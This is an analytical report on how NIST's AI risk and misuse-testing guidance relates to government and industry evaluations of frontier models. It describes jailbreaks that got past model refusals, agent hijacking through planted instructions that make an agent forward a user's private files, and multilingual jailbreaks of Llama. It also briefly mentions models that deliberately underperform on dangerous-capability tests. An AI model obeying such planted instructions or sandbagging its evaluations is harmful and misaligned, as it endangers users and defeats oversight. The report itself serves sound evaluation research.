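NIST released its draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, for comment on November 24, 2026, nearly three years after OpenAI's study. None of the trials or assessments above could have followed the published draft. Anthropic lists CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models, so government testers may have passed on similar advice earlier, but that would not count as influence from this document.

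The phrase "SI-Driven Uplift" in the title could mislead readers about what NIST wants to measure, because "SI" doesn't refer to a system more intelligent than people. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, with "Super" substituted for "Artificial". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

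"Uplift" is also ambiguous. Developers' system cards use it mainly for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but NIST used it for gains in workforce productivity in an earlier notice about a research collaboration with OpenMined, a maker of privacy software. The same trial design can test either kind, such as whether staff write reports faster with a chatbot or whether novices write better attack plans with one. A future system card that cited SP 2400-801 would therefore need to identify the test before the citation counted as evidence about misuse.

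The title alone doesn't show which studies NIST drew on or whether it recommends anything that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't already done. Developers' trials probably informed the draft, since they came first. NIST described the related draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, as documenting "preliminary best practices" at a time when consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. If it took the same approach to uplift, it would have needed to start with studies that others had already run. Comments on SP 2400-801 are open until February 22, 2027, so the companies that ran the early trials can still ask NIST to change it.

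## Do outside evaluators and government testers rely on them?

Judging by their citations, outside evaluators and government testers mostly don't rely on AI 600-1 or AI 800-1. The US and UK governments' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 list neither document in their references, and CAISI's 2026 assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, don't cite them either. The clear exception is an October 2024 red-teaming exercise in which NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tried out AI 600-1 on real AI products. The report on that exercise has not been published.

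A missing citation is weaker evidence here than in a company's policy. The US government testers worked for the institute that wrote AI 800-1, so they could easily have followed the draft without thinking to cite it. Their actual tests are better evidence of whether they followed it.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart both tested the same two models shortly before release and compared findings. In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their December report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered the same subjects except safeguards.

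Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. It then ran each command from the model in an isolated environment and sent back the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested.

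To test safeguards, the US institute sent Claude harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench, directly and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A language model graded each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). When the testers asked directly, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

The Claude report's 17 references and the o1 report's 13 are to benchmarks, software tools and research papers, and they show fairly well where the tests came from. Academic researchers built Cybench, and the UK institute adapted from METR just over half of its task families for software, AI development and general reasoning.

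Several of the testers' practices match AI 800-1. They first ran each test on a practice set of tasks and adjusted prompts and tools to improve the model's performance. They also compared the model with similar models already available, which is part of estimating marginal risk. Of the UK institute's 47 hacking challenges for o1, 32 were privately developed, which reduces the chance that the model had seen the answers in training.

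The o1 test also matches action GV-2.1-004 in AI 600-1, on involving national security professionals. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. This match is weak evidence that the testers relied on AI 600-1, because a federal agency could easily have thought to consult two others without it.

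Other parts of the tests fall short of AI 800-1's advice that red teams should match real attackers. The US institute applied its jailbreaks to Claude with little or no modification, and wrote that spending more time developing them would better represent well-resourced attackers. It also suggested using tasks tailored to serious misuse scenarios. In AI 800-1, that step comes near the beginning, when a developer writes threat profiles, but the institute's safeguard test began with a general dataset of harmful requests.

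Both reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release. In AI 800-1, a developer measures a model's capabilities partly to decide whether to release it. The government testers did only the measuring, so most of the draft's seven objectives didn't apply to them. The second draft of AI 800-1 quotes a presidential memorandum that asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to "issue guidance for AI developers", which may be another reason the institute's own testers didn't cite it.

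Where the tests and AI 800-1 agree, it's hard to tell which influenced the other. The first draft came out before both tests, so the testers could have followed it. But in November 2024 the US institute published the full instructions it gave its automated grader and the settings it used to run the models. The second draft, which suggested recording prompts and inference parameters, came out two months later. In this case the practice came first, and the institute probably wrote down some of what it had learned from testing.

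### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In July 2025, after the institute had become CAISI, the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan*, which directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's announcement of September 30, 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives the plan as the reason for the evaluation and mentions neither AI 600-1 nor AI 800-1.

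CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

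Only the jailbreak test fits squarely within AI 800-1, which is about people who deliberately misuse a model. In a hijacking attack, the user is the victim. For example, an attacker might send the user an email with hidden instructions, which the user's AI agent reads and follows, forwarding private files to the attacker. AI 600-1 covers such attacks under information security, and its information integrity category comes closest to the test of political narratives. CAISI could have organised much of the evaluation under AI 600-1's headings, but it used performance, cost, security and adoption instead.

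The hijacking tests also originated outside both documents. CAISI took AgentDojo, an existing test framework, and added tasks such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. NIST credits AgentDojo in its account of this work.

In an evaluation released on May 1, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that the model was unlikely to have trained on. CAISI found the model about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures put it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's method is consistent with AI 800-1's advice to check for overlap with the training data, although any careful evaluator would have the same concern.

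CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) is more useful to compare with AI 800-1 because it covers safeguards as well as capabilities. The table compares it with the joint tests of 2024.

| Advice in AI 800-1 | Joint tests, late 2024 | GLM-5.2 assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model's best performance | Adjusted prompts and tools on practice tasks | Used the developer's recommended settings, and its prompt for mathematics |
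| Check for overlap with training data | UK institute used private and public hacking tasks | Used private and public benchmarks |
| Test with and without safeguards | Tested an o1 version without its full safeguards, and Claude's safeguards in a separate test | Switched some safeguards of US models off for capability tests and on for safeguard tests |
| Give the red team a real attacker's advantages | Tried four jailbreaks on Claude, with little modification | Tried 30 public jailbreaks on cyber requests, but did not remove GLM-5.2's built-in refusals |
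| Keep records that others can reproduce | Published settings and the grader's instructions | Published settings and methods, but kept some tests private |

The closest match is in the third row. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers. It ran the safeguard tests on the public versions, which is almost exactly what AI 800-1 suggests. CAISI inherited AI 800-1 from its predecessor, so at least some of the testers probably knew the draft. But the practice is also common sense, because a model that refuses every hacking task would appear to have no hacking skill.

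CAISI departs most from the draft in the fourth row. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and retrain it not to refuse. CAISI acknowledged this and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A determined attacker would surely remove the refusals, so a tester who followed AI 800-1 closely would probably have tried to remove them too.

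Some of CAISI's progress seems to come from its own earlier work. In 2024 the US institute noted that its dataset couldn't easily test how models respond to attackers who hide their intentions. In 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 openly malicious cyber requests and ten tasks that involved building working exploits, with no malicious purpose stated. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests and none of the exploit tasks. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made the model's safeguards look much better than they are.

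The joint work with Britain continued in July 2026 with the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### METR and the independent evaluators

METR's December 2025 survey of 12 developers' safety frameworks covers much of the same ground as AI 800-1, but METR introduces it as including relevant guidance from two other outside sources, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. METR quotes them beside the companies' own policies, for instance on setting capability thresholds and updating frameworks. Both have legal weight for companies, so they matter more than AI 800-1, which is a dormant draft.

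The survey still helps show how widely developers had adopted some practices that NIST recommends. Eight of the 12 frameworks included conditions for halting development, and nine included them for halting deployment. NIST recommends having a plan to halt one or the other (action GV-1.3-007 in AI 600-1). Only seven frameworks described how evaluators would elicit a model's full capabilities, which is central to AI 800-1's advice on measurement. That number would probably be higher if most developers had worked through the draft. However, these counts can't show where a practice came from, and METR had been promoting both ideas before NIST published anything on them.

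Of the frameworks surveyed, Cohere's and NVIDIA's are the most likely to show traces of AI 600-1. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. Cohere's also covers child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers large-scale discrimination and manipulation. AI 600-1 includes close equivalents of most of these risks, but so do many other lists of AI harms, and METR attributes Cohere's choice to the company's focus on business customers.

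None of this shows whether METR cites either document in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or whether Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan or RAND cite them in their published work. AI 800-1 has long appendices on biological and cyber misuse, which a company that tests for those risks could use directly. It does not cover models that act against their developers' intentions, so researchers who study that problem would find little in it to use.

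So far, evaluators' influence on NIST's guidance is easier to trace than the reverse, since the Safety Institute cited METR's advice in both drafts of AI 800-1.

### The exercise that tried out AI 600-1

The best evidence of anyone using AI 600-1 to design a test is a government red-teaming exercise held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in Arlington, Virginia. The study was still unpublished when Wired reported on it in August 2025.

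*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers had two stated aims, to assess how secure each product was and to find out how useful AI 600-1 is in practice for judging the risks of generative AI and the remedies the document suggests. The paper names Humane Intelligence as one organiser and describes the other as an undisclosed US government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying Wired's reporting, identifies the exercise as part of a NIST programme.

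Four companies supplied systems:

- Meta's Llama, an open-weight language model.
- Anote, a platform for building AI models.
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars.
- A security product from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

The organisers chose the attackers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online contest and divided them into two teams. The Decoder reports around 40 participants, but it may have counted people with other roles. Each team used a purpose-built interface to try to make the products misbehave in ways described by six risk categories. The participants' second task was to judge how useful the framework had been for each product and each category.

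Participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks.

It's hard to tell how bad 139 successes is, because neither account gives the number of attempts or a breakdown by product. The teams succeeded more than a quarter of the time if they made 500 attempts, but only about once in 360 if they made 50,000. With 30 to 40 participants, the total comes to between three and five each over two days, which doesn't sound like much for skilled attackers. A trivial trick also counts the same as a serious leak.

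Participants found some of the profile's categories too vague to use. Neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues say which ones, and Kennedy and colleagues don't name the six categories either. The Decoder lists disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds between people and AI tools as examples of what the teams were looking for. These correspond to the profile's categories of information integrity, data privacy and human-AI configuration. Since the organisers asked for a judgment on every category, the unpublished report probably identifies the ones participants found too vague.

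The organisers may have expected this complaint, which is some reason to treat it with caution. Kennedy and colleagues list it as one of two criticisms of existing red-teaming that the exercise was meant to address, and Kennedy had already co-written a paper arguing that lists of harms need adapting to local circumstances. But the team that wrote up the exercise also included Reva Schwartz, who helped write AI 600-1 and so had an interest in the profile doing well.

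### Why the report stayed unpublished

A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report on the vulnerabilities was finished but never published. The participant notes the date, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. This is plausible, but the sources are unnamed, and the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden, so the change of government may have been only part of the reason.

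Participants and others had different theories about what the new administration would have disliked. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 partly fits the first theory because it called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. AI 600-1 has risk categories that touch on all three. But the plan also called for red-teaming of the kind the unpublished report describes.

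The decision limited AI 600-1's usefulness outside the exercise, because other developers never got to read which parts of the profile had worked. Company representatives attended, so Meta and the other companies could have fixed the flaws they saw, though neither account reports that they did.

### The ARIA pilot

The online contest that supplied the attackers was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme for testing AI applications in use. NIST designed ARIA with three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators confirm that an application can do what its maker claims. In red-teaming, testers then try to make it fail. In field testing, ordinary people use the application while evaluators look for good and bad effects.

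*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, each fitting one of three scenarios. The contest was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues write that participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

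NIST lists AI 600-1 among the references in its report on the pilot, and three of the profile's eight authors (Schwartz, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain) also worked on ARIA's design. Yet the scenarios don't follow the profile's 12 categories. Travel errors are a clear case of confabulation, and bad food advice might count as dangerous content. Spoilers are harmless, but an application that can't withhold one might also reveal a trade secret, which the profile covers under intellectual property.

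### Does the profile work as a test plan?

A tester needs to know what counts as a failure, who is attacking and with what access, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how to score the results. The profile's risk categories indicate only roughly what counts as a failure. Its suggested actions call for various kinds of testing but leave the test design to the tester.

Some categories are easier to turn into a usable test than others. If a chatbot explains how to join a terrorist group, almost anyone would mark that as a failure. Human-AI configuration is much harder to judge. If a user tells an office assistant that it's their only friend and it replies warmly, one tester might record an unhealthy emotional bond, while another might see ordinary politeness. A single reply may not be enough to judge, because people usually become attached over weeks and the exercise lasted two days.

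Scoring answers is difficult even with detailed instructions. For the Claude test, the US institute wrote a description of each of its five scores, then compared its automated grader with staff on 50 answers. The grader and staff gave the same score on 32 answers and were within one point on 47. The institute had tuned the grader on those same 50 answers, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. Two people working only from the phrase "information integrity" would presumably disagree more often.

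ARIA avoids much of this problem because its organisers began with a scenario. An evaluator can check fairly easily whether an application revealed the end of a film. But the result then needs interpreting, since a film guide that doesn't reveal endings might still produce disinformation. Humane Intelligence took a third approach later in 2024 with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They developed a method for finding harms specific to certain languages and cultures, covering nine countries, and the results provided data for new benchmarks. The exercise at CAMLIS could have provided similar data for AI 600-1 if its organisers had turned the 139 findings into public test questions.

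Participants at CAMLIS had the profile's six categories in front of them while they were attacking, so the profile influenced the testing as well as supplying labels afterwards. It would have made the most difference for risks they would otherwise have ignored. Security specialists testing workplace software might well not have looked for unhealthy emotional bonds without the list, whereas any competent red team would try to get personal data or hacking advice out of an AI product.

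## How do industry bodies and standards mappers use the two documents?

Industry bodies have made little visible use of either document. The Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026, and it names AI 800-1 as a source in one and AI 600-1 in none. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and compliance controls, has mapped AI 600-1 item by item, but the mapping can't show whether any company follows NIST's suggestions. The clearest effect is at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers added actions from AI 600-1 to their guidance for developers.

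### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), about testing models for dangerous abilities, is the only one of the five reports that names AI 800-1. The other four are *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

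| Subject of the report | Date | NIST text named | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessments | April 22, 2025 | AI 800-1, second draft | Members' practice, plus a list of outside publications |
| Risks and thresholds | June 18, 2025 | Neither | Members' safety frameworks |
| Mitigations | June 30, 2025 | Neither | Members' current practice |
| Third-party assessments | August 4, 2025 | Neither | Approaches that members use or have considered |
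| Cyber risks | February 13, 2026 | Neither | Discussions among experts at member firms |

Near the end of the first report, the Frontier Model Forum lists AI 800-1 among the publications it "draws on". The list also includes members' own safety frameworks, two METR documents, a Google paper, a RAND working paper, lessons from the UK's AI Security Institute and the recommendations of a California working group. This is a weak alignment claim because the Forum doesn't tie any test or threshold to a NIST practice.

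The report describes three ways to assess a model, from cheapest to most expensive. In a relative capability assessment, a developer runs automated benchmarks and compares the scores with those of a model it has judged safe enough to release. This can take a few days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. In a threat simulation, the developer acts out much of an attack with safe substitutes, for instance by having novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model.

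AI 800-1 also advises developers to start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results are worrying. Its second draft recommends comparing a new model with one that someone has already studied. That draft came out three months before the Forum's report and could have been a source for either idea, but members were already testing in tiers before NIST wrote anything, and the Forum presents all three methods as common practice.

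The Forum's suggestion to treat results as having "a limited validity time frame" is harder to explain that way. It reasons that people often find better ways to use a model within months of its release, so developers may specify when to test again. The first draft of AI 800-1 recommends stating how long red-team results should hold, and the Forum's advice comes closer to this than anything in the xAI, OpenAI or Google DeepMind frameworks.

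The Forum knew the first draft, since it had sent NIST detailed comments on it, but it links to the second draft, which no longer contains the recommendation. It also cites METR's guidelines on getting the best performance from a model, and METR had long warned that performance improves after training. So NIST is a plausible source for the time limit, but METR is at least as plausible, and a developer could reach the same conclusion by seeing users get better performance from a model than its own tests did.

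### Marginal risk without NIST

The Frontier Model Forum's report on thresholds discusses marginal risk at length but cites neither draft of AI 800-1. Marginal risk would have been the natural place to build on AI 800-1, because the Forum had asked NIST to clarify the point in 2024 and the second draft, published five months before the report, did so.

The report explains why the baseline is still in dispute. A developer can measure a model's risk against what was available on a fixed date or what is available now. With a fixed date, a careful developer may have to hold back a model while its rivals release similar ones. If the baseline moves, the danger can grow in small steps, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

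Suppose developers agree not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than 5 percentage points. Six models come out in turn, and each adds 4 points to what the previous one made possible. None breaks the limit, yet the novice's chance has risen by 24 points. Against a fixed baseline, the second model would already be over the limit, at 8 points. (These figures are illustrative.)

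The Forum's members had chosen different baselines by June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information then available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people couldn't already achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. The Forum calls the baseline an open question and suggests that the industry harmonise its practices, so it evidently didn't think AI 800-1 had settled the matter.

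The Forum does cite government sources to explain what counts as a catastrophe. It uses the UK's National Risk Register, which sets the level at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, and a definition from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. But it traces frontier safety frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023, along with practices from other high-risk industries and the later Seoul commitments.

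### Familiar advice, credited to developers

Much of the advice in *Frontier Mitigations* would fit into AI 800-1. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access and help as they expect a real attacker to have. NIST had recommended nearly the same thing for red teams. The Forum compares the practice to penetration testing, which security firms were doing long before either NIST draft. In penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its systems and may let them past the first defences to save time.

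The report also describes giving safety researchers a version of a model that refuses less often. This was one of the few recommendations in NIST's first draft without a supporting company example, so the match is more interesting than the one on red teams. But the Forum writes only that a developer "might" do this, which is weak evidence that any developer does.

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it was describing current and emerging practices for outside assessments because prescribed standards did not yet exist. The second draft of AI 800-1 was seven months old by then. The statement is accurate, since the draft was an unfinished set of voluntary guidelines, but it suggests that the Forum didn't think the draft met the need for standards.

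The Frontier Model Forum added that it was not attempting "a formal crosswalk" between its terms and existing standards on testing, but planned to publish one later. Its *Publications* page showed no title resembling such a crosswalk on September 10, 2026. The page lists 18 shorter issue briefs, a separate series that the results above don't cover.

The cyber report is perhaps the most surprising omission. The second draft of AI 800-1 has a long appendix on cyber misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum covers many of the same topics. The Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. AI 800-1's threat profiles contain most of these elements. But for the method, the Forum refers readers to older cybersecurity tools, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which breaks an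 attack into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The rest of the cyber report draws mainly on the Forum's member firms. It sets out the cyber thresholds of all six and finds that they have converged on two main concerns: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out whole attacks alone. Its only link to NIST's website, in an appendix of published evaluations, is to the US and UK institutes' test of o1 rather than to NIST's guidance.

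The Forum still talks to NIST regularly. It commented on an outline of a NIST testing standard in September 2025 and answered questions from CAISI about the security of AI agents in March 2026. But its technical reports still draw mainly on its members' practice. Another industry body, the AI Alliance, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations between the two drafts of AI 800-1. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the other evidence that companies and think tanks shaped the text.

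### How to make a crosswalk

The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) pairs AI 600-1 with the framework's own catalogue of controls, which are safeguards or processes that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. The mapping, dated March 27, 2026, follows the NIST method that Scarfone and colleagues described, and it proceeds in five steps.

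1. The mapper chooses a "focal document", here AI 600-1, and a "reference document", here version 2026.1 of the catalogue.
2. The mapper splits the focal document into separate items, so that each suggested action gets its own row.
3. For each item, the mapper looks for controls that cover similar ground. An item can have several, and each pairing gets a row.
4. The mapper records the basis for the comparison. In this mapping it is "Functional", which means comparing what the two items achieve instead of how they are worded.
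5. The mapper names the relation between them and scores its strength, from 0 for no relationship up to 10.

GV-1.3-003, for example, covers planning tests for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before developing a highly capable model. The Secure Controls Framework pairs it with control AAT-10, "Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Validation & Verification". The relation is "Subset Of", with a strength of 10, meaning the mapper judged that everything in NIST's action falls within the control.

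AAT-10 requires an organisation to have ways of testing AI for security, resilience and compliance throughout the AI's life. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. A bank could satisfy it by checking that its customer service chatbot doesn't leak account details. The bank would then have met a control with the strongest possible link to GV-1.3-003 without testing the chatbot on questions about pathogens.

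The set theory is correct, since an organisation that ran every test AAT-10 could conceivably include would also run NIST's tests. A developer that carries out GV-1.3-003 has therefore done part of what AAT-10 covers. But nobody runs every conceivable test, and an auditor can't fail a company for omitting one that the control doesn't mention, so a developer could pass an audit of AAT-10 without doing anything NIST had in mind.

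To find out whether anyone had carried out the action, a reader would need the test plan itself, dated before the model's development, and a record of periodic checks. The crosswalk includes neither and doesn't claim to.

Other rows lose even more of what NIST asked for.

| NIST action | Control it is paired with | Relation and strength | What the control doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002: minimum thresholds for deployment | GOV-05.1: performance indicators for the security programme | Intersects With, 5 | Any threshold for releasing a model |
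| GV-1.3-003: test plan for CBRN and cyber capabilities | AAT-10: testing of AI | Subset Of, 10 | CBRN, cyberattacks or a response policy |
| GV-1.3-007: plan to halt development or deployment | AAT-18.1: response to AI risks | Intersects With, 5 | Halting anything |
| GV-1.3-001: factors to consider in risk tiers | None | No Relationship, 0 | Not applicable |

The strangest pairing is in the first row, where the control is about indicators that help managers follow the security programme. A company could meet it by tracking how many employees finish their security training. "Intersects With" is an accurate label for such a weak link, but a company that summarised the mapping as "AI 600-1: covered" would leave it out.

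### One control for many actions

The opening part of the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, from GV-1.1-001 to GV-4.1-002, covers 32 of NIST's actions. It lists none as equal to a control, four as subsets of a control, 24 as only overlapping with one or more controls, and four as having no applicable control.

A single control, AAT-01, provides at least part of the match for 14 of the 32. It requires working policies and practices for managing AI risks. An auditor who confirmed AAT-01 once could mark 14 different NIST actions as at least partly met, from evaluating dangerous capabilities to involving national security professionals. The strength scores are also matters of judgment. Two actions are both subsets of AAT-01, but one scores 10 and the other 5.

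Another problem is that AAT-01 matches the first heading under Govern in the AI RMF almost word for word. It calls for "policies, processes, procedures and practices related to the mapping, measuring and managing" of AI risks, and the Secure Controls Framework very probably took this wording from the AI RMF. So in these 14 rows, the mapping partly pairs a NIST document with the NIST document it is based on.

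This matters when counting citations. A company might adopt AAT-01 because it follows the AI RMF, then use the crosswalk to claim a link with AI 600-1 without adding anything specific to generative AI to its practice.

The order of events also matters for other organisations that publish lists of AI risks or controls, including MLCommons (which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark), the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP and IBM (with its AI Risk Atlas). If one of them drew up its list before July 26, 2024, pairing that list with NIST's 12 categories is retroactive mapping. Neither the Secure Controls Framework's mapping nor the Forum's reports show which came first for any of the four organisations. The Forum's cyber report mentions OWASP, but for its list of common web application flaws.

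### What crosswalks are good for

Crosswalks are meant to save companies from proving the same thing repeatedly. The Secure Controls Framework, for instance, pairs its existing control on threat modelling with GV-3.2-005, which recommends threat modelling to anticipate risks from generative AI. A company that already keeps threat models for a security audit can start from those and check whether they cover its AI systems.

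A reliable crosswalk can save a company considerable time. Suppose four frameworks each ask for threat models, and collecting the evidence takes two days. A company that treats the frameworks separately would spend eight days. With a crosswalk, it might spend two days collecting the evidence and half a day adapting it for each of the other three frameworks, for a total of three and a half days. The time saved explains why companies want crosswalks even if nobody learns anything about safety from them.

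Mappings can also expose gaps. The Secure Controls Framework deserves credit for marking four of the first 32 actions "No applicable SCF control", since it has an interest in showing that its catalogue covers as much as possible. One of the four is GV-1.3-001, a list of factors to weigh when sorting AI systems by level of risk, including malicious use and psychological effects on users. Another, GV-1.6-003, covers what to record in an inventory of AI systems, such as the origin of the data and known problems. A company that built its whole programme from the catalogue would see from these rows that it had to write something new.

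A gap counts as evidence of changed practice only if someone closes it. The mapping identifies the four missing controls but doesn't record a remedy for any of them. Good evidence would be a later edition of the catalogue that adds a control for risk tiers, with a note tracing it to GV-1.3-001, or a company's record that it found the gap through the crosswalk and then changed its procedures.

### The Berkeley profile

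*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from Berkeley researchers for companies that build large, general-purpose models. Version 1.0 came out in 2023, before AI 600-1 existed. Version 1.1 followed in January 2025 and, according to its version notes, added actions and resources from AI 600-1.

The Forum's reports and the crosswalk show no dated change like this one. There is little doubt that AI 600-1 changed the text, because the additions came six months after NIST published the profile, the earlier edition could not have contained them, and their source is stated. The notes don't list each addition, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to see how much NIST contributed.

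The profile was already close to NIST's thinking, so the additions were easy. Barrett and colleagues arrange their guidance under the AI RMF's functions and subcategories. They also list nine steps they expect every user to take at a minimum, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, red-teaming models, and revisiting these matters at each major development or deployment decision.

Some of the material in the Berkeley profile that resembles AI 600-1 predates it. On thresholds, the profile quotes the 2023 AI RMF, which already advised organisations to stop development and deployment safely when the risks were unacceptable. AI 600-1 makes a similar point in GV-1.3-007, its action on a plan to halt. A developer with such a plan could have taken it from either NIST document or from the first version of the Berkeley profile, and only a specific citation would show which.

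The Berkeley team also went further than NIST, using the NIST profile as one source among several and deciding for itself which dangers mattered. Version 1.1 expands the treatment of models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and of models that recognise their own situation. The team includes loss of control over an AI system, which AI 600-1 omits, among the factors that could lead to catastrophe.

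They also made a crosswalk, a separate document that maps the profile to standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments. The crosswalk records how the team's existing advice relates to other texts, whereas in the revision the team changed the advice itself. A developer that followed version 1.1 closely would therefore do some things because NIST had suggested them.

The profile is also voluntary guidance, so its use of AI 600-1 doesn't show that any developer acted on those recommendations. A further companion document tries out the guidance on recent foundation models in what it calls a "retrospective" test. A high score would therefore show that a developer's practice matched the profile, but not that the developer had followed it.
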